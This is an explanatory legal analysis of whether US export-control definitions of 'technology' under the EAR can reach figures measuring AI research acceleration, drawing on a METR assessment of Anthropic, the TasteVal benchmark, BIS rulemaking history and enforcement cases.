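# Whether US export-control definitions of "technology" can reach measures of AI research progress

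## Export controls and measures of AI research progress

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which cover knowledge as well as goods such as machine tools, sensors and computer chips. Emailing unpublished process notes for a controlled chip to a colleague abroad is an export, just as shipping the chip abroad is.

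AI companies now produce figures for how fast AI research is moving, or for how much AI itself speeds that research up, and these figures fit awkwardly into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For example, "twice as fast as a year ago" gives a speed but not the methods used to reach it. Whether the EAR can cover such a figure depends mainly on their definition of "technology", which is roughly information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and on a few related rules.

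### How the EAR work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) now authorizes the EAR. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force for most of the time until ECRA passed. Under ECRA, the executive branch must restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security. It must also restrict exports when foreign policy or international obligations require it. A wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, so companies take even unlikely readings of the rules seriously.

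Almost everything in the United States, sensitive or not, is "subject to the EAR", as are US-origin items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made items that contain enough US content or derive from US technology. The phrase means only that BIS has jurisdiction. An office chair in Ohio is subject to the EAR, for example, but its maker can ship it to France without a licence. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

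The Commerce Control List is the main tool for classifying an item. BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions chapter of the EAR, describes it as ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, each with the same five groups: equipment, test and production gear, materials, software and technology. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), in which the first digit gives the category and the letter gives the group. The entry for certain advanced chips, 3A090, is in category 3, electronics, and group A, equipment. The 2025 entry for AI model weights, 4E091, which BIS has since removed, was in category 4, computers, and group E, technology. An exporter finds the entry, reads the reasons for control, and checks them against a chart of countries.

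Most items match no entry on the Commerce Control List and are classified as EAR99. They usually need a licence only if they are going to an embargoed country such as Cuba, a buyer on BIS's list of restricted parties, or a prohibited use such as missile work. Information may therefore fall outside the EAR, fall under BIS's jurisdiction as EAR99 but ordinarily need no licence, or match a list entry and need a licence for some destinations.

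A progress figure has few ways into this system. The EAR regulate "items", and an item is a commodity, a piece of software or technology. BIS defines a commodity as any article, material or supply other than technology and software. A number in an email is none of those things, and it isn't software either. If the EAR cover it as an item, they cover it as technology. The inquiry then runs through five questions:

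1. Is the information technology at all?
2. Is it "required" for an item that the control list names? Most technology entries on the list reach only the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled performance level, characteristic or function.
3. Has anyone published it? Unclassified technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further is outside the EAR, with narrow exceptions.
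4. Is anyone exporting it? Sending it abroad counts, and so does a "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.
5. Can BIS demand a licence even though no list entry fits? It has a device for this, the "is informed" letter, by which it tells one company that a stated export now needs a licence. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bears on this question.

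If the information is not technology, the controls on items do not apply to it, and the remaining questions hardly matter. If it is technology but is not required for anything on the Commerce Control List, it is EAR99, and BIS still has jurisdiction over it and may be able to restrict it by letter. If the information has been published, the controls almost never apply, whatever the answers to the first two questions.

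### What progress figures look like

The simplest public example is a benchmark trend. The research group Epoch AI maintains the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale so that models from different years can be compared. The slope of the best score over time measures how fast the field is progressing. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Anyone can compute such a trend from public scores, and it contains no description of how Anthropic trained the model.

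Outsiders cannot see unreleased models or how much of a company's research its own AI is doing. The evaluation group METR tried to provide this information about Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

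METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks (those that can be clearly stated and graded) around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. This conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. Other defensible choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gave 1.4.

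METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) offers a serious rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun that year and still active after METR's report came out. The index's frontier had already roughly doubled its slope in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. Anthropic may therefore have got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) a year later than OpenAI did, with help from coding agents mattering less. The public scores are consistent with both explanations. Choosing between them would require knowing which parts of Anthropic's research sped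 up, and when.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still state its highest-level conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much less compute a given result takes as methods improve), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

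Anthropic was willing to release one figure but not others, a choice it made without reference to any export rule. The choice doesn't quite follow the distinction between speed and know-how, because some of what it withheld also seems to be measurement.

Outsiders can also measure progress with experiments they design themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is intended to measure one part of research skill, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The AI model being tested acts as a researcher but can only describe experiments. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of chip time. The benchmark has eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same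 conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

The score, called a multiplier, is the compute an expert needed to reach a result divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same runs on the quality of each model's final result, ignoring the compute it used, they found no acceleration, and that score doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

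Numbers like these are direct inputs to forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing model of AI timelines, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call the substitution naive. They published the results, the scoring method and an outline of the set-up, but withheld the tasks because future models could learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test.

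### Reasons to restrict and reasons to disclose

The published argument for secrecy that is easiest to find comes from a company. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company's head of UK and Ireland to a committee of the British House of Commons, says the omitted material is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. A government could make the same argument about foreign laboratories. A rival that learns which line of research paid off can skip the ones that did not, and one that learns where a leading laboratory expects to get stuck can plan around the obstacle. Even the rate of progress alone has some intelligence value, since it helps a foreign government judge how large a lead it faces and how much to spend on closing it. It is doubtful that the rate would help foreign researchers much.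 All they could learn from "twice as fast, mostly because of AI" is to use AI in their research, which they hardly need to be told.

Those who want disclosure mostly want it for oversight. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, so the speed of research helps decide which precautions apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public version of that risk report, from August, had said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa relates that the private version was less sure, and that METR worked out a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Readers of the public text had no way to know how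 close the call was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as the price of getting a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.)

For Anthropic, White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and describes them as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair replied the same day, December 4, 2026. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts the case against publishing commercially sensitive material but argues that Anthropic could still show the material to Parliament in confidence, and asks for the unredacted report on those terms by December 11.

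Sharing the redacted pages in confidence with a committee in London seems a sensible compromise, but if they contain "technology", sending them there from California is an export, even with a promise of confidentiality. Putting the same pages on a public website would normally take them outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export control on progress figures could therefore restrict confidential oversight by allies more than it restricts publication.

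### Four sample disclosures

Real cases are messy, and the most interesting parts of the METR report are blacked out. Four invented disclosures make the legal tests easier to apply. Suppose that a US developer of advanced AI models holds each of these in its American offices, that none is classified, and that none has yet been published:

1. A headline figure. It is one sentence: "our research moves twice as fast as a year ago".
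2. A breakdown of that figure by month and research area. The table might show, for instance, that work on reinforcement learning sped up threefold from spring onwards while work on training data barely changed.
3. Method-level results. This is a table of which changes to the training process cut the compute needed, and by how much. A row might read: new ordering of the training data, 15 percent less compute for the same score.
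4. A measurement package, containing the test tasks, the code that runs and scores them, and the logs of the experiments behind the headline figure.

The headline figure clearly corresponds to METR's published conclusion. The breakdown is close to the acceleration figures for individual stages of model training, which Bot Mutiny notes are missing from the public version. The method-level results may be closest to the algorithmic-progress estimates that Anthropic redacted, although those could just as well be totals that aren't broken down by method. TasteVal's withheld tasks are one part of a measurement package, and its run logs would be another.

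The samples differ in how useful they would be to a competent outsider. Nobody can train a better model from the headline figure. The breakdown shows where the gains were, but not the specific changes that produced them. A rival laboratory could immediately start testing the changes listed in the method-level table, even if the table does not explain how to implement them. The measurement package is harder to assess. It is designed for measurement, but its logs may record hundreds of experiments, including the failures, and its code is software, which the EAR treat as a separate kind of item with its own entries.

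## Whether a progress figure is information "necessary for development"

BIS's definition of technology covers information "necessary for" the development, production, use, operation, installation or repair of an item, similar activities, and any other activity named in a technology entry on the control list. Only "development" matters much for a progress figure, because people can copy, run or repair a finished AI model without knowing how fast a laboratory's research is moving.

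On the most natural reading, the headline figure is not technology, and the breakdown by month and research area probably isn't either. The method-level results probably are, at least in part, and the experiment logs in the measurement package probably are too. Most of the argument is about the word "necessary", but the other words in the definition also matter.

### The words of the definition

"Information" covers a great deal. A note to the definition allows any form, tangible or intangible, and its examples include conversations, blueprints, photographs, formulae, tables, models, manuals and whatever a visitor can learn by looking at a machine. So the headline figure does not escape because it is a single spoken sentence. ("Models" here presumably means engineering models. The word already stood between "diagrams" and "formulae" in 2001.)

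The fact that the breakdown is a table doesn't help the case for coverage either. The Bureau of Industry and Security first proposed including a list of the forms technology may take in the definition. Its final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), moved the list into a note because the list "illustrates rather than defines" technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also treats technology as only one kind of information. Its 2015 proposal for the same rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, states that information "of any sort" outside the definition is not subject to the EAR. BIS added a note to the regulations to make this explicit, and no commenter objected. A company can therefore hold very sensitive information that BIS has no power over under the EAR.

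BIS defines "development" broadly, as related to "all stages prior to serial production". Its examples are design and the research, analyses, concepts and data that go into it; building and testing prototypes; pilot production; turning design data into a product; and work on configuration, integration and layout.

These examples suit factories better than AI laboratories. An AI developer trains a model once and then copies it onto as many servers as it needs, so the closest equivalent to serial production is probably the release of the finished model. Choosing the training data, trying out changes on small models and testing half-trained versions would all come before release. In a note on another definition, BIS explains that a new version of a commodity is in development until it enters production if it changes the commodity's basic performance. By analogy, work on the next model is development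 even while customers are using the current one.

Most of what an AI company's researchers do is therefore development of something. But the information has to be necessary for development. It is not enough that it was produced during development, since the same is true of the design team's payroll records.

A particular AI model is an "item" because its code is software and BIS treated model weights as technology in its 2025 control, but a research programme is not an item. A further note to the definition counts a redesigned item as a new one, so the technology for the changed design belongs to the new item.

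The final rule illustrates this note with a switch that a company makes for civil aircraft and later modifies for military ones. The information common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the additional or different information needed for the military version falls under the military entry. If the same logic applies to AI, each retrained version of a model is a new item, and information about what the developer changed, such as a table of changes to the training process, is technology for that item.

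### How "specific" left the definition

The definition used to look narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) defined technology as "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of "a product". The information took the form of technical data or technical assistance, and assistance could mean instruction, skills training, working knowledge or consulting. Under that wording, a company could have argued that "our research moves twice as fast as a year ago" was too general to count, however it might be used.

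The definition of "technology" that BIS proposed in June 2015 omits the word "specific", as does the definition in the final rule, which took effect on September 1, 2016. BIS gave no reason for the omission in its discussion of "technology", though it explained much smaller changes at length, including the choice between two verbs in the list of forms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably did not mean to widen the definition by leaving the word out. It said the 2015 revisions were generally not intended to change the scope of the terms materially. Their purpose was to bring the EAR closer to the State Department's separate rules on military exports. BIS also explained that the old and new definitions are both based on the one used by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The two should therefore mean roughly the same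 thing.

The University of Washington's glossary entry *Technology* still gives "specific information" as the text of the regulation, although the word "specific" has been removed. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), has the current version.

ECRA, the statute behind the EAR, defines its terms in 50 U.S.C. 4801. The deemed-export clause in the US Code's *Definitions* (2019) covers technology or source code "relating to" an item, which is a looser link than "necessary for". That clause describes which releases count as exports, so the information released must still qualify as technology. Exporters have to work from BIS's current definition, but the statute's language would matter more if BIS tried to write a broader one.

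The definition no longer includes the word "specific", so a developer can no longer argue that a statement such as the headline figure falls outside it merely because it is general. But that doesn't explain why anyone would need the figure to build a model.

### Two readings of "necessary"

The EAR do not define "necessary". On a strict reading, information is necessary if nobody could develop the item without it. On a loose reading, information is necessary if it materially helps someone develop the item.

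The strict reading excludes too much. A good engineering team that lost its process notes for a chip could usually rediscover the process or find another that works as well. Almost no know-how would then count as necessary, and the definition would cover almost nothing. A more workable test is whether someone building that item, to that design, would have to get the information from somewhere. The recipe for an alloy passes this test even though other alloys exist, but a sales forecast for the alloy does not.

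The loose reading covers too much. A supplier's price list, news of a competitor's hiring plans and a good book on management all help a company develop a product. Under this reading, an email about hiring plans to someone in Cuba could be a violation. An agency might still favor the loose reading, because most of the extra information would be EAR99 and the burden on exporters would be small.

Elsewhere in its definitions, BIS distinguishes between needing something and benefiting from it. Accessories are "not necessary for" the operation of the equipment they go with, but "enhance [its] usefulness or effectiveness", like the bag that collects cut grass on a riding lawnmower. A "library" is a collection of technical information that "may enhance the performance" of equipment. Build-to-print technology lets a capable manufacturer make a part from drawings without learning how the designer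 arrived at it. It includes test and inspection criteria only if they are "necessary to verify that the commodity is acceptable".

These entries cover other subjects, such as a lawnmower bag, so they are weak precedents for AI research. Still, it is hard to argue that "necessary" means "helpful" in a chapter that uses the two ideas as opposites.

The best evidence for a wider reading is in the 2016 rule, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined a request from four commenters to replace "necessary" with "required". BIS explained that "required" is a defined term for certain technology on the control list, and that not all technology subject to the EAR is on that list. "Necessary" must therefore cover more than "required", but the difference could be just the ordinary know-how that any maker of the item needs, in addition to the special part responsible for a controlled level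 of performance. Nothing in the answer suggests that BIS wanted to include information a maker could do without.

The two readings give different results for the four sample disclosures, mainly for the breakdown:

| Disclosure | Would someone building the model need it? | Would it materially help? |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | No | Hardly |
| Breakdown by month and area | Probably not | Probably |
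| Method-level results | Often, depending on the row | Yes |
| Measurement package | The logs, largely yes; the test tasks, depending on their use | Yes |

One way to check the middle column is to ask what would happen if the developer lost each kind of information. Without the headline figure, it could still train its next model as planned. Without the breakdown, its managers might assign staff less well, but the engineers could still build the same model. Losing the method-level results would be more serious, because the team would no longer know which changes to include and would have to rerun the experiments. Losing the logs would be worse still, since they may also record the settings of each run.

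The sample row in the method-level table, "new ordering of the training data, 15 percent less compute for the same score", plausibly qualifies as information necessary for development, because it records a design choice and the measured reason for it, and BIS counts design analyses and design data as development. The row doesn't give the ordering itself, which an engineer would need to build the model, but the 15 percent figure matters earlier, when someone decides whether to include the new ordering in the design.

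That row can be necessary for development even if a rival couldn't build anything from it alone. One blueprint out of five hundred is technology, although nobody could build the machine from it. By the same test, the headline figure falls outside the definition because a builder doesn't need it, whatever other information the builder has.

Whether the test tasks are "necessary for development" depends on how the developer uses them. If it uses them to choose between half-trained versions of a model, they are part of testing a prototype, and the team could not continue without replacing them. If it uses them only to measure afterwards how fast research has progressed, development could proceed without them. Many test suites probably serve both purposes.

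### The case for coverage

The case for coverage starts from the breadth of "development". Researchers at an AI company spend much of their time trying a change on a small model, measuring the result and deciding whether to keep the change. This is fairly plainly design research and prototype testing, and the measured results are design data. A progress figure summarizes many such results. If the individual results are technology, it would seem odd for the summary not to be.

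Results also help a rival choose what to work on. Suppose a rival has ten promising changes to test, only one of them works, and each test occupies its only large cluster of chips for a week. It would need five and a half weeks on average to find the one that works by testing in random order, but only one week if it already knew which change had worked elsewhere. The breakdown helps in the same way but less precisely, since it shows which research areas are speeding up.

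In its 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refused a request to exclude from "technology" the specifications from which a maker designs or builds a product, because such specifications "are not always outside the scope" of development or production technology. A specification may state what a product has to achieve without saying how to achieve it, so information that lacks instructions is not automatically outside the definition.

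In the same document, BIS wrote that a fairly reliable test of whether a technology is subject to the EAR is whether it is something its holder "would readily share with competitors." Anthropic plainly would not readily share much of METR's evidence. It withheld that material on the ground that it could speed up other developers, which sounds very much like an admission that the material is useful for developing AI models.

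These arguments work well for the method-level results and the logs, but less well for the headline figure, because combining results removes the information a builder needs. Nobody can work back from "twice as fast" to the experiments behind it, just as nobody can work out one employee's pay from a company's average salary. The breakdown by research area is somewhere in between. It might contain more of that information if an area were so narrow that only one method could explain its speed-up, and it would then amount to a method-level result.

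The rule of thumb about secrecy is of limited use in deciding whether information is technology. BIS offered it while rejecting a request to exclude some proprietary system descriptions. BIS wrote of "a particular technology", so it was distinguishing technology that is subject to the EAR from technology that is not. Companies also keep customer lists, profit margins and merger plans from competitors, but that doesn't make them technology. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is good evidence that some of the material would help a rival, but that is enough only on the loose reading of "necessary". The redacted material also included forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress alongside other content, so a single reason given for all of it doesn't establish the status of each part.

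### The case against

A progress figure such as "twice as fast as a year ago" describes work already done but doesn't explain how to do it. In that respect, it is more like a company's revenue growth than BIS's examples of development technology. Those examples, in the entry on build-to-print drawings, are design methodology, engineering analysis, and detailed process or manufacturing know-how, all of which an engineer could apply in practice.

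The objection that a progress figure does not show how to develop anything is persuasive but has limits. BIS lists photographs among the forms of technology, although a photograph gives no instructions. It also declined to exclude specifications, which may set a target without a method. The objection is stronger when it rests on the word "necessary", because an engineer may well need a photograph of a part or the specification of a component but has no comparable need for a research rate.

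The way the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats decryption keys supports the narrower view. Its 2015 proposal would have counted keys, passwords and network access codes as technology when they gave access to other technology. One commenter objected that keys are not technology, and another pointed out that a key may be hardware or software. BIS agreed with both in the final rule, removed keys from the definition and wrote a separate provision for passing on what it now calls access information. A key may be more useful than any progress figure to someone trying to read stolen designs, and may even be indispensable, yet BIS chose not to call it technology. A breakdown that points a rival towards promising research is, at most, a similar aid to obtaining technology.

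The precedent is limited because BIS was solving a practical problem, not ruling on every kind of information that leads to technology. Companies store and send keys separately from the data they unlock, and commenters feared that each key would become a separately controlled item. Still, BIS wrote a new provision where the definition fitted badly, which it would have had less reason to do if "necessary" already covered everything useful.

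A separate objection is that the information must be necessary for the development "of an item", whereas a statement such as "Our research moves twice as fast as a year ago" describes a company's research programme. The statement would remain true if the company cancelled its next model, and it would not help anyone identify which model the supposed technology was for. The EAR also define basic scientific research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", so research under the regulations need not have a product behind it.

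A supporter of coverage can correctly reply that technology need not belong to a single product. BIS states that different products may share the same "required" technology, and a training method that a company uses in five models is surely technology for all five. But there has to be at least one model that someone would develop with the information. The method-level results easily meet this condition, because a developer tests a change to training in order to put it into a model. Most of the logs meet it too. The objection to coverage is therefore strong for the headline figure, fairly strong for the breakdown, and very weak for the more detailed disclosures.

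### Knowing that something can be done

Sometimes the most useful thing to learn about an invention is that it works. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, so none had to fear spending a fortune on a weapon that could never work. A progress figure can have a similar but smaller effect. A laboratory that doubts whether AI can speed up AI research may stop doubting when a competitor reports that its research has doubled in speed.

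Knowing that a method worked for a competitor is valuable because it can change a laboratory's decision to try it. Suppose a laboratory thinks a new training method has a 30 percent chance of working. Trying it costs $10 million, and success would be worth $20 million. The expected gain is 0.3 × $20 million − $10 million, or −$4 million, so the laboratory does not try it. If the laboratory then learns that the method worked for a competitor and becomes certain that it would work again, the expected gain rises to $20 million − $10 million, or $10 million, and the laboratory tries it.

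But the laboratory still has to spend the $10 million. It has learned that the work is worth doing and has received none of the information it needs to do it. The Soviet Union knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work, but it took four more years to test its own, even with technical information from spies. In a milder example from AI, if nostalgebraist's account is right, Anthropic needed about a year to match gains that OpenAI's reasoning models had already shown to be possible.

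The definition of technology depends on what a developer needs, not on what the information is worth. The date of a competitor's next product launch may be worth millions, but it is not technology. Value is a good reason for a government to want a control, and it can guide BIS in deciding what to put on the control list or Congress in deciding what powers to give BIS. But it cannot make information necessary for development when a developer could do without it.

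The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has addressed a similar question about factory visits. It explained in 2015 that merely seeing equipment does not necessarily release technology, and that an inspection has to "actually reveal" it. Not everything visible about a machine is technology, so a foreign engineer who sees a new machine running can learn that someone can build it without necessarily receiving technology.

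The proposed rule counted information "gleaned through visual inspection" as a form of technology. A commenter argued that "gleaned" made the value of the information depend on the viewer's ability, which is "unknowable and unquantifiable", and suggested "revealed" as a more objective measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and changed the word in the final rule. This puts the focus on the content of the disclosure, which makes it harder to argue that a progress figure becomes technology because a sufficiently clever rival could infer something from it.

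The 2015 draft would have excluded from "technology" any information on the "basic function or purpose of an item", which might have exempted a bare statement that a model can do a certain thing. BIS dropped the exclusion in 2016 as too vague, adding that other provisions already covered its substance. A company therefore has no express exemption for high-level statements and has to rely on the definition itself, which ought to be enough for the headline figure.

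The method-level results are the hardest place to separate knowing that something works from knowing how. "New ordering of the training data, 15 percent less compute" doesn't specify the ordering, which is the hard part because there are countless ways to order a data set. But if another row read "batch size doubled halfway through training, 8 percent less compute", an experienced engineer could make that change the same afternoon with no further information. (The batch size is the amount of data a model processes before each adjustment.) That row would describe the whole method, so an exporter who shared it would be sharing part of the design, even if they claimed it was only a measurement.

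## How the rules treat test results and performance data for other products

BIS was making rules about measurements of other products long before anyone tried to measure the speed of AI research. The EAR broadly let people describe how a product performs, but restrict information that someone could use to make or redesign it. Most measurements only describe performance, but some reveal how to make or redesign the product, and the provisions on satellites, engines, drawings and sales offers help to show which.

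### Satellite telemetry and system descriptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, excludes telemetry data and "non-proprietary system descriptions" from the regulations, along with published information and the results of fundamental research (§ 734.3(b)(3)).

Telemetry is mostly the readings that a spacecraft sends to the ground. A note to the aerospace category of the control list defines the term in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers data sent to or from a spacecraft, "whether real or simulated", if they only concern the spacecraft's health, operational status, measurements or function, or are raw output from its sensors. Temperatures, battery charges, positions and scientific images all qualify. Converting the raw data into readable units does not change their status. The exclusion does not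 cover classified technical data, or source code and commands that control the spacecraft.

Some of these readings would interest a competitor. Years of battery data, for instance, could show a rival satellite maker how quickly a type of cell wears out in orbit. BIS excludes the readings anyway, which suggests that information is not technology merely because it would help a developer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not define "system description". Its 2015 draft referred to "non-proprietary general system descriptions", but BIS removed "general" from the final rule because the word could be ambiguous and subjective. When a commenter complained that "system" was too narrow, BIS replied that other provisions could also take technology outside the Export Administration Regulations.

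This exclusion would not help an AI company much. An unpublished headline figure is probably proprietary in the ordinary sense, since the company has kept it private. The figure also describes a research programme more than a system.

The State Department's rules on arms exports are more generous here, at least as written. The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* excludes telemetry, basic marketing information on function or purpose, and general system descriptions of defense articles from the information those rules control. It does not require the descriptions to be non-proprietary. The definition of "defense article", as reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, has the same exclusion for marketing information and system descriptions. A confidential but general description of a missile is therefore expressly excluded, while a similar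 description of a civilian machine tool is not. BIS probably thought that its definition of technology already left out most such descriptions, since it would be strange for the government to control the machine tool more tightly on purpose.

### What an express exclusion implies

Lawyers often treat a list of exceptions as complete. Under that approach, BIS's exclusion of spacecraft telemetry would imply that measurements are otherwise technology, so the rules would still cover jet engine readings and the results of AI experiments.

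The lack of a specific exclusion for a measurement is weak evidence that the EAR cover it, mainly because BIS can regulate a measurement only if it meets the definition of "technology". The exclusions therefore can't be a complete list of the information the EAR leave uncontrolled.

The history of the telemetry note also suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was reassuring exporters. In 2014 many satellites were moving from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Control List, and their makers wanted to know what they could still send abroad. According to BIS's *Clarifications and Corrections to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014), the note "clarifies" that telemetry is not within the definition of technology for the spacecraft entries. In *Public Notice 9688*, the State Department likewise accepted a request to make clear that such "housekeeping"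 data fall outside both agencies' rules.

BIS, however, limited the telemetry note to the technology entries in the aerospace category and did not say that operating measurements are never technology. The word "clarifies" may not mean much, since an interim rule six months earlier had already attached a similar note to one of the entries, and BIS was partly cleaning up its own recent work. An AI developer can cite telemetry as an analogy, but it still has to argue from the definition of "technology".

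### Test criteria, test results and test software

BIS's definition of build-to-print technology includes test and inspection criteria only if a manufacturer needs them to check the finished part.

Suppose the drawing of a steel bracket comes with a requirement that the bracket hold 500 kilograms without bending more than a millimetre. The manufacturer needs that figure to check whether each bracket is acceptable. It does not need a study of how forty earlier designs failed, and including one would reveal the designer's engineering analysis, which a build-to-print package must not do.

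Unnecessary test criteria fall outside build-to-print technology, but they may still be controlled as another kind of technology, perhaps the more sensitive development kind. The build-to-print definition also covers only criteria, meaning what to test and what counts as a pass. It does not cover results, such as a certificate recording that one bracket held 540 kilograms.

The control list makes a similar distinction for software. Aerospace entry 9D004 covers certain test software that collects and processes data in real time and adjusts the test as it runs. A note excludes acceptance-testing software that only determines whether an item has been properly assembled or repaired. BIS is more likely to control the tools for a test when engineers can learn more about the design from it.

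Another part of 9D004 provides perhaps the best argument that performance data can be controlled. It covers software for predicting heat, mechanical and combustion conditions inside aircraft gas turbine engines, but only if the developer has validated the predictions with performance data from actual engines. A neighboring entry, 9E001, covers technology for developing that software. Engine measurements are arguably necessary for developing it, since the software would not meet the terms of the entry without them. It is less clear whether they are also "required" in the narrower sense that the control list uses. Still, measurements can be used to develop a design tool as well as to describe a finished machine, and the logs of AI experiments can serve the same purpose when researchers use them to predict how a larger model will perform.

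### Specifications shown to customers

Companies selling complex products abroad generally need to tell buyers what the products do. The eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* has a licence exception for "sales technology", which it defines as data supporting an actual or prospective quotation, bid or offer to supply an item. The data must be of a type that companies customarily send with such an offer, and must not disclose detailed design or production technology, or the means of reconstructing the item. BIS says it wants to prevent disclosures detailed enough for the recipient to put the technology into production. Companies can export data that meet these conditions to any destination, within the general limits on all licence exceptions.

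A chipmaker can use this exception to tell a foreign buyer how fast a chip runs, how much power it draws and at what temperature it fails, but not to send the layout of its circuits. The exception suggests that BIS regards some sales data as technology, since otherwise nobody would need permission to send them. However, BIS is concerned with recipients who could make the item, and a buyer who knows only a chip's speed would need to know much more to make one.

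The exception would be of little use for overseeing AI companies. A developer that gives its model's test scores to a customer in Paris is supporting an offer, but the British parliamentary committee that asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report is not a prospective customer. Anthropic would need some other basis for sending the redacted pages if they contain technology. Companies also don't customarily include research rates or experiment logs in a quotation for access to a model.

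### Penalty cases

No public BIS penalty case seems to rest on test results alone. The closest cases involve specifications, designs or testing tools.

BIS imposed a penalty of nearly $375,000 on a company that it charged with uploading specifications for a controlled item to a Chinese manufacturer's online portal. The item was controlled for national security and regional stability reasons, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalties Issued for Export Violations*. The case confirms that a specification can be technology. A 3D-printing company whose exports to China and Germany included aerospace and military design documents received a larger penalty of $2.78 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$2.78 Million Penalty for Illegal Aerospace and Military Exports to China*. Design documents are clearly know-how, so that case does little to settle whether measurements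 count as technology.

Testing was part of a scheme to send technology for two converter chips, worth about $1 million, to a Chinese research institute. According to an order of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a man named Huang was responsible for coordinating consultants in the United States who would "design and test" the chips. The institute would presumably also have received the test results. But BIS classified the exports as technologies for developing, producing and using the chips, and the order does not depend on the test results.

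The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) covers sensors and software worth about $72 million that two subsidiaries of the German company supplied to the Chinese firm Huawei without a licence. One subsidiary made CycurHSM, a program that secures the electronics in cars, and tested every new release on microcontrollers derived from US technology or software. Because BIS treats testing as a stage of production, it considered the microcontrollers a major component of the plant that produced the program, which brought the program under the EAR. BIS did not claim that the test results were technology, but its reasoning could matter for AI because a set of test tasks that a developer must run before each release might be necessary for the model's production as well as its development.

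One case that involved flight-test data concerned CIFER, software that builds a dynamic model of an aircraft from measurements of its flights. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that a defendant planned to sell the software to Beihang University in Beijing without a licence. BIS had put the university on its Entity List, a list of restricted parties, because of its involvement in Chinese military rocket and drone programmes. The item at issue was again the tool, and it mattered a great deal who the buyer was. But the software works only because detailed measurements contain a lot of information about the aircraft, and with enough of the right data an engineer can work out part of how it behaves without seeing its design documents.

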